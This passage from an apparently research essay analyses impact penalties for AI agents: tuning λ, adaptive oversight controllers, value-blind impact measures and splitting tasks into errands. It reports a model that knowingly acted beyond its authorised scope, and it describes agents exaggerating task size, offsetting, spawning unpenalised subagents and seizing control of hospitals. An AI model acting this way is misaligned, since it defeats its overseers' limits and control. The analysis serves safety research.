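The agent may have the best information about what its work will change, but it also has a reason to exaggerate. The careful cure scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 at a declared size of 1,000, but 0.697 at 100,000 for the same work. If the agent chooses the declaration to maximise its penalised score, it will always declare the largest size it can.

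A separate system could make the estimate instead, as long as it estimates the intended effect and not the total impact of the agent's plan. Otherwise a reckless plan would look like a bigger task and receive a weaker penalty. Suppose the agent planned to cause 100,000 units of damage on its way to the book. A system that took this as the size of the task would lower λ to about 0.000003, and the plan's total penalty would be only 0.3.

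Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a signal that the designer should give feedback. The agent could then start every task with a strict λ and ask for help when it found a valuable plan with a large impact. It would rarely ask for help on errands. On the disease, the designer would have to judge the agent's plan, which is easier than predicting the size of every task but still requires them to spot the missing checks.

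A small task can still do a lot of harm. Schimpf and Fluri give the example of a robot that tramples a small child in its way while fetching its owner a coffee. This is a good reason to keep λ high on errands, because the size of a task limits only the impact the agent needs to have.

Developers of commercial AI agents tend to describe a task's scope in words. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to limit damage from a model's mistakes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that when instructions are incomplete, an agent should fill in the details while carefully controlling its real-world effects. The agent therefore has to judge for itself part of what the task allows.

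Agents sometimes get this wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved on "laziness" but fell short on staying within scope and authorisation. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it was still difficult to balance keeping an agent within its scope against letting it push through obstacles. Setting λ neither too high nor too low is a similar problem, although an instruction in words is not a numerical penalty. A better estimate of the task's size would not fix every such failure. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, the earlier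 GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then did it anyway.

### Errands inside a large project

Ending a disease involves thousands of errands, such as fetching samples and moving equipment, and a vase may be in the way during any of them. If the designer sets λ to 0.0003 for the whole project, the agent's penalty for breaking a vase is 2 × 0.0003, or 0.0006. Whether this protects the vase depends on how the designer scores the errand.

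If an errand is rewarded only for helping the cure, saving a few seconds on the way to the freezer adds far less than 0.0006 to the score, so the robot goes round the vase even though λ is low. It breaks the vase only when the time saved makes a real difference to the project. But if the designer rewards each errand separately, with the usual gain of 0.05 for the shortcut, the same λ is much too low and the robot breaks the vase every time.

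A designer who gives an errand its own reward therefore has to give it its own λ too. The robot would fetch samples at a λ of 0.3, and the agent would return to 0.0003 for the steps that change the world, such as distributing the drug. Somebody has to decide which steps are errands. If they treat distribution as an errand, the project stalls before anyone benefits. The robot breaks the vase if they give an errand the lower λ but keep its separate reward. If the agent makes the decision, it again has an incentive to exaggerate.

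### Lowering λ until the agent works

A designer with no good estimate of a task's size could start with a high λ and lower it slowly, as TurnTrout recommends. The buffer criterion can measure the designer's margin for error. For the disease task, once satisfactory behaviour is certain, 1/λ can triple before any catastrophe becomes possible, or increase 4.5-fold under the refined criterion.

The starting point also has to be right. TurnTrout gives the hypothetical example of a team that has proved its agent has a buffer and plans to start at a 1/λ of 1. The plan could still be unsafe, because the buffer is a ratio and doesn't show whether 1 is small in the team's units. TurnTrout suggests starting with the impact of making one paperclip and going up by the same amount each time.

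The size of the steps also matters. Lindner and colleagues warn that lowering λ by a fixed amount each time may take it straight from a value at which the agent does nothing to one at which the agent behaves unsafely. In the disease task, with the careful plan worth 0.7, the working range is 0.00025 to 0.0007. Suppose the designer starts at 0.01 and subtracts 0.002 each time. The agent is still idle at 0.002, and the next step takes λ to zero, which removes the penalty.

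Halving λ is safer, because repeated halving can't miss a range whose top is more than twice its bottom, though it can miss a narrower one. If skipping the checks adds 100 units of impact instead of 200, the working range is 0.0005 to 0.0007. A designer who starts at 1 and keeps halving goes from about 0.00098 to 0.00049 and misses it. Lindner and colleagues say that other common tuning procedures have the same problem, and cite Armstrong and Levinstein's point that the useful range can be very small and hard to find safely.

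A designer can make some of these mistakes in simulation, where they do no harm. Lindner and colleagues describe testing an agent in a series of increasingly realistic environments. For example, a designer could run a trading agent on historical prices and then on deliberately extreme inputs. Schimpf and Fluri object that any development environment contains only part of the real world. This objection matters more for ambitious tasks, because a test room can closely resemble the one where a robot will fetch a book, but no test can reproduce the effects of a cure on a whole society.

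### Adjusting λ after every action

Overman and Bayati automate the tuning and continue it while the agent works. In their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, a main agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility, $U$. A group of overseers, which can be smaller AI models, also scores each action. The penalty, Δ, adds up how far the overseers' scores for an action differ from their scores for a safe baseline action, much as AUP adds up changes in attainable value. The system picks the action with the highest $U - \lambda_t \Delta$ and then observes a loss, $\ell_t$, between 0 for no harm and 1 for the worst harm. It updates the penalty strength with the rule

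$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here α is the average loss the designer is willing to accept and η is the step size. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.1, a full loss raises λ by 0.095 and a safe action lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 safe actions to offset one full loss.

The designer no longer has to choose λ, only an acceptable rate of harm. Overman and Bayati prove that after $n$ actions

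$$\text{average loss} \le \alpha + \frac{(\bar{\lambda} - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the starting value and $\bar{\lambda}$ is a value at which the agent always takes the baseline action. If $\bar{\lambda}$ is 1 and λ starts at zero, the average loss can be no more than 16% after 100 actions and 6.1% after 1,000. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen. It does assume that the baseline action never causes a loss and that the system sees each loss accurately and immediately.

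The value $\bar{\lambda}$ comes from a separate threshold for each situation $s$, above which the agent takes the baseline action, $a_0$:

$$\lambda^*(s) = \max_{a} \frac{U(s,a) - U(s,a_0)}{\Delta(s,a)}$$

If no action has more utility than the baseline, the threshold is zero. Otherwise it is the highest ratio of extra utility to impact among the available actions. This equals the working range's upper limit, $u/N$, when the careful plan has the best ratio. $\bar{\lambda}$ is the largest of these thresholds. If the errand and the disease are both worth 1, as in the first version of the example, the threshold is 1 for the errand and 0.001 for the disease.

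This causes problems when one controller handles both tasks. Suppose λ is at 0.05 after a series of errands when somebody asks the agent to end the disease. The agent refuses, which counts as a safe action, so λ falls by 0.005. If the request is repeated, λ reaches 0.005 after nine refusals and zero after ten, skipping the disease's working range, which in this version runs from 0.00025 to 0.001. The agent therefore goes straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour, as Lindner and colleagues describe for manual tuning.

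### Results in two text games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games in which a player can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose among about five actions at each step, and five overseers running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the actions on qualities such as honesty and fairness. The baseline was the action with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that minimum. λ started at zero and had a step size of 0.1. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in each game.

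| Setting | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |

The violation rates came close to the targets in both games without a new search for λ. With a 15% target, the reward did not fall measurably in the first game but fell by about a fifth in the second. With a 10% target, λ peaked at an average of 0.57 in the first game and 0.76 in the second. This suggests that the games may have needed different fixed settings, although the peaks varied from run to run. Separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the violations, so the results depend partly on that model's judgement.

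A smaller experiment compared the method with a fixed λ. An agent crossed a grid where animals were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. On matching 70-step journeys in summer, an agent with λ fixed at 0.2 did 88 units of harm and the adaptive agent did 61. In winter the fixed-λ agent did less harm than the adaptive agent, 19 units against 55, but it once waited for 33 steps in a row and visited only 19 cells, while the adaptive agent visited 36. Over longer runs in which both agents harmed animals on about 22.5% of steps, the adaptive agent earned a total reward of 70 and the fixed-λ agent earned 62.

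Adjusting λ helped here because the danger changed gradually, so recent losses were a reasonable guide to the next few steps. The task stayed the same size. In the text games, too, the agent faced a long series of similar choices. Neither experiment included a sudden move from a small task to a very large one.

### A large task after many safe errands

The method can fail on such a move even when a suitable fixed λ exists. When the designer values the disease task 1,000 times as much as the errand, any fixed λ between 0.25 and 1 makes the agent do both carefully.

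Suppose λ starts at 0.6 and the controller adjusts it with a step size of 0.1 and a target of 0.05. The agent completes 100 errands without an accident, and λ falls by 0.5, to 0.1. The robot still goes round the vase at this setting, so no loss occurs to raise λ again. Then somebody asks the agent to end the disease. The careful plan scores 1,000 − 100 = 900 and the careless one scores 1,050 − 120 = 930, so the agent skips the checks.

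The controller responds by raising λ, but only to 0.195, because the loss can't exceed 1. That is too low to stop the agent from skipping the checks on a second disease as well. The average loss over the 101 tasks is still about 1%, far below the 5% target, so the method has met its bound.

Scaling the loss to the damage doesn't solve this. Breaking a vase has a hundredth of the impact of skipping the checks, so if skipping the checks counts as a loss of 1, breaking a vase counts as 0.01. That is below the target of 0.05, so the controller would lower λ after every broken vase.

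Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is "not as well-suited for extremely rare catastrophic events" and should complement monitoring of individual actions. A designer could reduce the problem by using one controller for small tasks and another for large ones, but someone would then have to specify which tasks are large.

The controller for large tasks would also have very little to learn from. The harm from a drug can take years to appear, and Overman and Bayati show that if the system learns of a loss only after a delay of up to $D$ actions, the bound rises by $D/n$. Starting λ at the high value $\bar{\lambda}$ helps, because the total loss after $n$ tasks is then at most $\alpha n + 1$. Over 1,000 errands with a 5% target, the extra 1 hardly matters, but for a disease the agent will end only once, it allows the worst possible outcome.

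## Do the most ambitious tasks defeat every fixed setting?

Choosing λ for each task, or adjusting it after every action, only helps if some value of λ makes the agent do the task safely. For the most ambitious tasks, there may be no such value. A transformative task, one that changes life for most people, can alter the world about as much as a catastrophe does, so a penalty that depends only on the amount of change may not distinguish between them.

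### The argument from equal impact

The argument has four steps:

1. A transformative task has an intended effect as large as the effects of some catastrophes.
2. A value-blind deviation measure, which counts how much changes but not whether the change is good, therefore gives the task and one of those catastrophes a similar impact.
3. The designer's reward contains mistakes, so a catastrophic plan may earn at least as much as doing the task properly.
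4. If that plan also has no more measured impact than the proper one, it scores at least as well at every λ.

The last step is simple algebra. Suppose the proper plan earns $u$ and has an impact of $N$, while the catastrophic plan earns $v$ and has an impact of $C$. The catastrophe's lead is

$$(v - \lambda C) - (u - \lambda N) = (v - u) + \lambda (N - C)$$

If $v$ is at least $u$ and $C$ is at most $N$, neither term can be negative. Raising λ can't remove the lead, and widens it if $C$ is less than $N$. A high enough λ will make both plans score below doing nothing, but the proper plan never scores higher than the other. This holds for the large task by itself, so giving that task its own λ doesn't help.

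A catastrophe can even have less measured impact than the intended task. Suppose that people with a disease live another 2 years untreated and another 30 if cured. The agent earns 1 point if nobody has the disease any more, which it can achieve by curing all the patients or by killing them. If the measure counts the years of life that the agent adds or removes compared with the inaction baseline, curing a patient counts as 28 and killing one counts as 2. The agent will then kill the patients under any penalty strong enough to influence its choice but not so strong that it does nothing.

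Relative reachability would avoid this particular problem, because it penalizes only losses, and killing the patients removes every future in which they are alive. But it penalizes welcome and unwelcome losses alike. If a state is just a list of which species exist, wiping out either a disease-causing parasite or honeybees makes half of all states unreachable.

### Toxic waste at every setting

The chemical plant that Lindner and colleagues imagine has the same problem on a much smaller scale, because its penalty measures the mass of waste but not its toxicity. Suppose the harmless reaction and the toxic one each earn 1 point, but the harmless one releases 30 units of waste and the toxic one releases 10.

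| Penalty strength | Plant closed | Harmless reaction | Toxic reaction | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | either reaction |
| λ = 0.02 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | toxic reaction |
| λ = 0.05 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | toxic reaction |
| λ = 0.2 | 0 | −5 | −1 | closes the plant |

With these numbers, the penalty makes matters worse, because any λ between 0 and 0.1 gives the agent a reason to prefer the toxic reaction, and an agent with no penalty has no such reason.

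The designer could fix this by counting each unit of toxic waste 20 times. The toxic reaction would then have an impact of 200, and the agent would choose the harmless reaction at any λ between 0 and 1/30. But the designer would have to know which products are toxic, and in the example some of the possible reactions are unknown. The penalty would also depend on how bad each kind of waste is, not only on how much the plant releases.

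### A catastrophe slightly larger than the task

The argument is weaker if the catastrophe has more measured impact than the task. Suppose the task earns 0.9 and has an impact of 1,000, while the catastrophe earns 1 and has an impact of $C$. The agent prefers the task to doing nothing if λ is below 0.0009, and prefers the task to the catastrophe if λ is above $0.1/(C - 1{,}000)$. Some λ meets both conditions only if $C$ is above about 1,111.

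| Impact of the catastrophe | Working range for λ |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | none |
| 1,100 | none |
| 1,200 | 0.0005 to 0.0009 |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 to 0.0009 |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 to 0.0009 |

When the catastrophe has an impact of 1,100, lowering λ takes the agent straight from doing nothing to causing the catastrophe, as it did with the skipped checks.

The earlier condition for careless shortcuts applies here too. Written for whole plans, it is

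$$\frac{C}{N} > \frac{v}{u}$$

The catastrophe must exceed the task by a larger factor in impact than in reward. If the task earns 0.99 when done properly, the catastrophe's impact needs to be only about 1% larger than the task's, but if the task earns 0.5, it needs to be twice as large. This is another reason to follow Armstrong and Levinstein and give the agent a bounded reward whose maximum it can almost reach without doing anything extreme.

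Small measurement errors can eliminate a narrow range of workable λ values. Suppose the task's true impact is 1,000 and the catastrophe's is 1,200. If the agent overestimates the task's impact by 10% and underestimates the catastrophe's by 10%, it measures them as 1,100 and 1,080, and it prefers the catastrophe at every λ.

Effects that nobody cares about can have the same result. Naiff and Goel repeat an example from Armstrong in which an AI learns that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth. Over a billion years this will shift the planets' orbits, and killing every human is a trivial change compared with moving that much mass. Suppose the task has an impact of 1,000 and a catastrophe has an impact of 10,000, and both also disturb the orbits, which adds a million to each. Their impacts become 1,001,000 and 1,010,000, a difference of less than 1%, so the working range disappears.

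The designer also has to worry about the catastrophe with the lowest measured impact, rather than a typical one, because the agent chooses whichever plan scores best. Yudkowsky's entry on low impact in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, warns that an agent blocked from one plan may turn to a very similar plan whose impact the measure misses. He expects this to become harder to prevent as agents grow more capable, because they can consider more plans than their designers can check.

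### Objective, safe and useful

An impact measure may need information about human values to give every catastrophe a high impact and every useful task a low one. On AXRP (2021), Filan asked what, apart from what people care about, separates an agent that deliberately sends a hurricane into an important city from one that shifts the weather just by moving around. Krakovna doubted that a measure could be useful without such information, and credited the point to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher.

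Shah's version of the criticism is that an impact measure can't easily be objective, safe and useful at once. Objective means that it doesn't depend on human values, safe means that it rules out every catastrophic plan, and useful means that the agent can still do worthwhile things. Objectivity and safety are easy to achieve without usefulness. If the agent's reward can't exceed 1, a penalty of 2 for doing anything is objective and safe, but the agent never acts.

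Shah used the board game Go to show that impact depends on what people value. If people had cared enormously about remaining better than machines at Go, AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players, would have been a catastrophe, even though it physically changed very little. An objective measure would give AlphaGo the same impact in that world as in ours, so the measure would be wrong in one of them.

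Turner replied that people don't really have goals like that. He argued that real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals, while a low-impact agent could win at Go and still leave people able to switch it off. Shah agreed that the Go example was rather extreme but thought the general problem remained. He expected that loosening AUP enough for an agent to carry out interesting plans would also allow catastrophic ones.

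The argument from equal impact supports this expectation for any useful plan that has a catastrophic counterpart of the same measured size. It doesn't show that every useful plan has one, and Shah did not claim to have proved the conflict. Shah's fairly modest minimum requirement was that a measure should prevent human extinction while allowing most of what people already used AI for. Few of those uses had nearly as much impact as a catastrophe, so a value-blind measure might meet that requirement and still fail on a transformative task.

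Another critic pointed to a kind of disaster that is particularly hard to separate from success. Suppose people use AI to negotiate treaties, reform institutions and manage new technology. Success would change almost everything, but people may instead gradually lose control over several months or years, without any single unusually large event. A penalty on the amount of change does little to distinguish these outcomes, because the good one may involve just as much change as the bad one.

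### Yudkowsky and pivotal acts

Yudkowsky wanted low-impact agents partly for very large tasks. In his Arbital entry, he considers using one for a pivotal act, a single action that greatly improves humanity's chances of surviving the development of AI. If the act prevents a hostile AI from turning galaxies into paperclips, it affects all those galaxies. On a measure that includes effects that far in the future, the act's intended effect is much larger than human extinction.

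He describes several ways this could go wrong. The saved galaxies might push the measure to its maximum, so that further damage on Earth would add nothing to the penalty. The agent might carry out the act in the way least likely to work, because a failed act changes less. Or it might succeed and then restore the original danger to offset its success.

Exempting the act's consequences from the penalty would again require knowing what people value, so Yudkowsky looks for a distinction that doesn't depend on that knowledge. If an agent paints all cars pink, people will notice their pink cars under almost any plan, but only a few plans use paint made of tiny machines that copy themselves. A measure could penalize only consequences that are unusually large for the task.

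Yudkowsky doubts that this is the right distinction. If someone asks an AI to shut down a nuclear plant, they want it to be especially careful about radiation rather than release as much as a typical shutdown would. The method also needs some way of counting plans. Many of the possible ways to reduce a disease to zero cases might kill the patients, and the measure would then treat those deaths as normal.

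In a comment under the Arbital entry, its author says the worry would ease if an AI learned a simple concept that covered everything it shouldn't do, left room for pivotal acts, and didn't break down when the AI searched hard for exceptions. These conditions resemble Shah's, but leaving room for pivotal acts is a much stronger requirement than keeping ordinary uses of AI possible.

Yudkowsky also suggests a more limited use for an impact measure. The agent could list all the large effects of its plan, in order of size, and ask its operators about them. The measure would not have to distinguish a cure from a massacre, because both would appear near the top of the list and the operators would reject the massacre. This use involves no λ, so the argument from equal impact doesn't apply. But the list has to be complete, and the agent must have no incentive to influence which effects its operators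 approve.

### Power instead of physical change

Turner replies that an impact measure shouldn't count physical change. Rotating a distant shell of stars that nobody can ever reach would be a far larger physical change than ruining the Earth, but it would make no difference to anybody. According to Turner, an event is a big deal to people if it changes their ability to get what they want, and an AI with a bad goal mainly threatens that ability by gaining power.

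Turner therefore proposes a penalty on changes in the agent's power, meaning its general ability to achieve goals. An agent making paperclips could improve its production process, but it would lose reward for building many factories or copying itself. The designer wouldn't need to tell the agent what people value. If Turner is right that bad goals lead to catastrophe through the pursuit of power, a good task and a catastrophe of the same physical size can have very different measured impacts.

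Suppose the agent can either find a cure and give the formula to doctors, which earns 0.9 and increases its power by 5 units, or take control of every hospital and laboratory, which earns 1 and increases its power by 1,000 units. The agent hands over the formula for any λ between about 0.0001 and 0.18. The cure's effect on people's lives no longer restricts λ, because the doctors and patients bring about most of that change themselves.

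The errand is now the harder case. Breaking a vase hardly affects the robot's power, so suppose it counts as 0.01 units. If the shortcut that breaks the vase is worth 0.05, preventing it takes a λ above 5, and at that setting the agent would refuse to work on the disease. A single setting, such as λ = 0.1, can prevent a takeover on both tasks, but it won't stop the robot from breaking the vase.

Whether a transformative task can score low on this measure depends on how the agent does it. Even if the agent only has to hand over a formula, it may need laboratories, money and new biotechnology to find that formula, and each of these could increase its power. The increase may be small if people own the laboratories and run the experiments. But an agent that has to overcome opposition needs more power than its opponents.

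In 2018 Turner said that nobody had yet named a goal that AUP couldn't pursue in a low-impact way. Turner later named one, which was to keep the future stable and in line with human values using a single agent. Such an agent would need enough power to stop hostile superintelligences, and the penalty would restrict it just as it would a dangerous agent. Turner concluded that people couldn't simply ask an AUP agent to solve all their problems. So Turner accepts that the penalty interferes with some of the most ambitious tasks, including many pivotal acts.

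By July 2020, Turner also no longer endorsed the long checklist that the 2018 work used to judge impact measures. The checklist required, among other things, that a measure be independent of human values and of how the agent represents the world. Turner now thought Shah's three properties were about right. Turner still considered power the right thing to penalize, but acknowledged a gap between that idea and a formula that implements it, and broadly shared other researchers' pessimism about using impact measures in practice.

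One reason for the gap is that an agent can act through others. Naiff and Goel report Armstrong's result that if a measure penalises increases in what the agent itself can do, the agent can create a second agent that it doesn't control and that has no such penalty. The second agent can then gain power without adding to the first one's measured impact. Persuading a person to do the work could have the same effect.

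Measures based on the state of the world, such as Armstrong and Levinstein's list of coarse variables, don't have this loophole, because they count a change no matter who makes it. But they also count everything that doctors and patients do with the cure. So a designer who wants to avoid the argument from equal impact by measuring the agent's power needs another way to deal with helpers.

A power penalty can also miss disasters caused by carelessness. If the agent hands over a formula it hasn't checked, the drug may injure millions of people without making the agent more powerful. Turner answered that people would switch the agent off, which would reduce its power, and AUP penalizes decreases too. An agent that foresaw this would avoid plans its operators would object to. Shah replied that the measure would then no longer be objective, because it would depend on human values through the decision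 to switch the agent off. Turner's solution would also work only if people discovered the harm while they could still switch the agent off.

### Penalties for smaller jobs

Many supporters of impact penalties never meant them for transformative tasks. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, distinguishes an AI that pursues short-term goals set by its users from one that plans for the long term and chooses its own activities. On this view, a penalty belongs on the task-based kind, and that AI's inability to transform the world safely is not a defect.

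This is a fair reply if the tasks are small, but a task can have a definite end and still be very ambitious. Yudkowsky's example is painting all cars pink, which would affect every car owner, and he hoped that task-based AIs could perform pivotal acts. Ending a disease is also a bounded task. Limiting penalties to bounded tasks therefore avoids the argument only if the designer also limits the size of the tasks.

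Turner suggested that low-impact AIs might answer technical questions, such as how to make more powerful AI safe. Giving an answer is a small action, but Turner recognised that people's use of the answers could have large effects. If the impact measure counts those effects, the task is ambitious again, but if it ignores them, the penalty doesn't protect against a harmful answer.

A different proposal is to use the penalty only while an AI is learning what people want. At first it might do the laundry and wash the dishes under a strong penalty. As it gathered evidence about human values, the designer would gradually weaken the penalty until the AI could do consequential work such as running a company. This fits the reading of λ as the designer's doubt about the reward. The proposal is based on the view that no fixed setting suits both kinds of work, and it depends on improving the reward before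 the ambitious tasks begin.

The argument from equal impact fails if the AI learns well enough that its reward correctly gives the catastrophe 0 instead of 1. When the two have the same impact, the task then beats the catastrophe at any λ below 0.0009, even with no penalty. But the designer needs to know that the learning has succeeded, because an AI that has learned the wrong values could be most dangerous just as the penalty is removed.

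Others see an impact penalty as insurance against a bad reward, and the condition for a working range shows how much insurance it provides. Some λ works as long as the reward overrates the catastrophe by a factor smaller than $C/N$, compared with the reward for doing the task properly. If the least catastrophe has an impact of 10,000, the protection falls as the task grows:

| Intended effect of the task | How far the reward can overrate the catastrophe |
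|---|---|
| 1 | up to 10,000 times the task's reward |
| 1,000 | up to 10 times |
| 5,000 | up to 2 times |
| 10,000 | not at all |

These figures are the most generous ones, because they assume that the agent can't settle for a partial version of the task and that the designer picks λ well. With the right penalty, an agent doing a small task won't cause a catastrophe even if its reward is very wrong. But if the task's impact is as large as a catastrophe's, the penalty can't correct a reward error that makes the catastrophe look as good as the task. This limit is reasonable if the penalty is used only for small tasks.

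### Penalties that take values into account

The conclusion that every λ fails depends on two premises: some catastrophe has no more measured impact than the task, and the reward rates that catastrophe at least as highly as the task. The first premise is likely, but not guaranteed, if the impact measure ignores what people value. It can be false if the measure takes those values into account, so the argument doesn't apply to every possible impact penalty.

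Lindner and colleagues describe a general form that allows this. Slightly simplified, the deviation is

$$d = \sum_x w_x \, f\big(V_x(\text{baseline}) - V_x(\text{actual})\big)$$

Each $x$ is a source of value, such as people's survival or hospital income. $V_x$ is how well the world does on it, $w_x$ is its weight, and $f$ determines whether gains count as well as losses. Suppose the designer counts only losses and gives survival a weight of 1 and hospital income a weight of 0.01. A cure that costs hospitals 500 units of income has an impact of 5. Killing the patients costs hospitals the same amount and also reduces survival by 1,000, for an impact of 1,005. If both plans earn 1 point, the agent chooses the cure at any λ between 0 and 0.2.

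The difficulty is choosing the sources of value and their weights. Lindner and colleagues note that a designer can get these wrong for the same reasons as the original reward, and consider the choice an open problem. A designer who forgot to include survival in both the reward and the penalty would still face the original problem.

Naiff and Goel nevertheless think that learning what counts as impact may be easier than learning everything people value. They give several reasons, which are much stronger for errands than for transformative tasks. One is that the measure only has to be accurate for small impacts, as long as it steers the agent away from large ones. But an agent that has to end a disease must be allowed to have a large impact, so the measure has to be accurate for large impacts too. Another is that a designer can safely overestimate impact, although this makes the agent less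 useful. But overestimating the impact of a cure could stop the agent from providing it.

They also expect people to agree more about impact than about values. They suggest that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that the invasion of Poland was impactful but disagreed about whether it was good. That kind of agreement is enough to keep an agent from doing something as drastic as an invasion during a small task like fetching a book. It doesn't help an agent choose between two ways of transforming the world, because everyone would agree that both have an enormous impact.

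## Can a large task be split into small ones that each pass?

A designer who wants large results could keep λ at a strict value that protects the vase and give the agent the project as a long series of tasks, each small enough for it to accept.

Suppose λ is 0.1 and ending a disease has an intended effect of 1,000. Dividing up the work doesn't help by itself. If the agent does the job in 1,000 steps with an impact of 1 each, every step costs 0.1, and the total penalty is still 100 against a single reward of 1. Cutting the steps finer can't lower the total on a measure that behaves like a distance, because a route through intermediate states is never shorter than the direct one. The agent's decision changes only when the designer pays for each piece separately:

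| How the agent receives the cure | Total reward | Total penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| one task, done in a single step | 1 | 100 | −99 |
| one task, done in 1,000 steps | 1 | 100 | −99 |
| 1,000 errands worth 0.001 each | 1 | 100 | −99 |
| 100 errands worth 1 each | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1,000 errands worth 1 each | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

In the last row, each errand nets 0.9, so the agent does them all. Splitting therefore works by multiplying the total reward. The designer has valued the cure at 1,000 times as much as the book, as in the common currency, but may not have noticed.

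The agent accepts $k$ errands worth $r$ each, with a total impact of $N$ spread evenly over them, if λ is below $kr/N$. This limit rises with $k$, so anyone can get a project past any λ by cutting it into enough pieces. That includes bad projects, such as taking control of every hospital in a country through 1,000 small purchases. The agent weighs each purchase alone, so the person who splits the task is left to judge whether the total impact is acceptable.

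### Harm in one errand and harm in all of them

Splitting the task makes the agent more careful about harm that falls within a single errand. Suppose checking the new drug is one of the 1,000 errands. The agent still gains 0.05 by skipping the checks, but doing so adds a side effect of 200, and the penalty of 20 easily deters it. Even if the side effect is only 20, which left the undivided task with no working range, the penalty of 2 exceeds the gain and the agent does the checks. This happens because splitting multiplies the reward for the whole project but not the gain from this one shortcut.

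The result is different if every errand offers its own small shortcut, because splitting the task then multiplies the gains from carelessness too. Suppose each shortcut gains 0.005 and adds a side effect of 0.01 units. The penalty for that side effect is 0.001, less than the gain, so the agent takes the shortcut every time. After 1,000 errands the side effects add up to 10 units, equivalent to five broken vases.

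The agent scores this as a good trade because it gains 5 points in total for a penalty of 1. Whether it is good for anyone else depends on what the 5 points represent. If each shortcut saves four seconds, the agent has done five vases' worth of damage to finish a very long project about an hour early.

Raising λ helps only up to a point. Any value between 0.5 and 1 prevents this particular shortcut and still lets the agent do the errands. But the condition for a working range applies to each errand separately. If a shortcut is worth 0.5% of an errand's reward and adds less than 0.5% to the errand's impact, no λ that permits the errand will prevent the shortcut. Over the whole project, such shortcuts can do almost 5 units of damage.

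### A fresh baseline for every errand

The stepwise inaction baseline makes this accumulation hard to see because it already includes the damage from earlier errands, so the agent never compares the world after 1,000 errands with the world before the first. Krakovna and colleagues chose this baseline so that the agent receives the penalty for a change only once, at the same time as the reward.

Slow effects are also easy to miss unless the agent looks ahead, as with the off-switch in the Correction gridworld. Turner and colleagues' planning agents compared outcomes at a single later moment, so they missed anything that happened afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues' formula covers all later moments but discounts them. With a discount factor of 0.996 per step, a permanent harm that begins 1,000 steps later counts for less than 2% as much as one that begins immediately.

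An alternative is to measure impact from the start, using the ordinary inaction baseline. The agent is then penalized at every step for all the changes still in place. Suppose it has 1,000 steps and can do one errand in each. If a shortcut in the first errand has a side effect of 0.01, the agent receives a penalty of 0.001 at each of the 1,000 steps, or 1 point in total, so it doesn't take the shortcut. It takes such shortcuts only in the last four errands.

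The penalty on intended effects also rises. An errand done with $k$ steps left, counting the current one, now scores $1 - 0.1k$, which is positive only in the last nine steps. If the agent can't undo its errands, it waits through the first 991 steps and then does nine. If it can undo them, it scores higher by repeatedly completing an errand for the point and reversing it in the next step. This is offsetting again, and it earns roughly 450 points while curing almost nobody.

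Naiff and Goel suggest a middle course, in which the agent plans for a limited period and compares the plan with doing nothing for that period. They think some short-term offsetting is desirable, such as closing a door after use, but that undoing old changes can badly hurt people who have since made decisions based on them. If the period is ten steps and the agent can't undo its errands, it gains from nine in ten errands but from the shortcut in only four in ten. This would prevent more than half of the small side effects without stopping much of the work. However, an agent that could undo its errands would still reverse some of them, and any harm that appeared after the ten steps would not be counted.

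Naiff and Goel also describe a penalty from Charlie Griffin and colleagues (2022) that measures from the start but counts only the change in the total since the previous step. Apart from discounting, these changes add up to the difference between the final state and the baseline, so the agent is no longer penalized repeatedly for the same errand. The penalty for each errand is 0.1 again, and the agent does all 1,000. But the penalty for each small side effect is also 0.001 again, so side effects accumulate as before. Once the errands run out, the agent can also reduce its total penalty by 0.1 for each errand it undoes.

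A designer could instead keep a running total of penalties and stop the agent when the total gets too high. The 2018 version of AUP did this by carrying past penalties forward within a fixed period. But the total includes the intended effects, which in this example are a hundred times larger than the accumulated damage. A limit of 1,005 would allow the cure and rule out the 10 units of side effects, but to set it, the designer would have to know the size of the cure to within half a percent. A lower limit would stop the project before it was finished, and starting a new total for each errand would bring back the original problem.

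Measuring impact from the start also gets harder as a project goes on. Schimpf and Fluri object that the agent has to keep a simulation of the world without itself running from the first step, and errors in the simulation build up. After ten years of errands, the agent would be comparing the real world with a simulation that had accumulated ten years of errors. With the stepwise baseline, the agent only has to simulate from the latest step.

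### Pieces that do nothing until the last one

So far each errand has had an impact of 1, its own share of the whole. This is realistic for work such as vaccinating one village at a time, but not for work whose pieces achieve nothing until somebody puts them together.

Suppose the disease ends only when all 1,000 errands are complete. An agent that compares each action with stopping now will find little impact in the first 999. The last errand changes the world by 1,000 units, so at λ = 0.1 it scores 1 − (0.1 × 1,000) = −99, and the agent refuses it. Using a separate agent for each errand can be worse. If each agent expects the others to succeed, its own errand decides whether the cure happens, so all 1,000 agents count the full impact and refuse.

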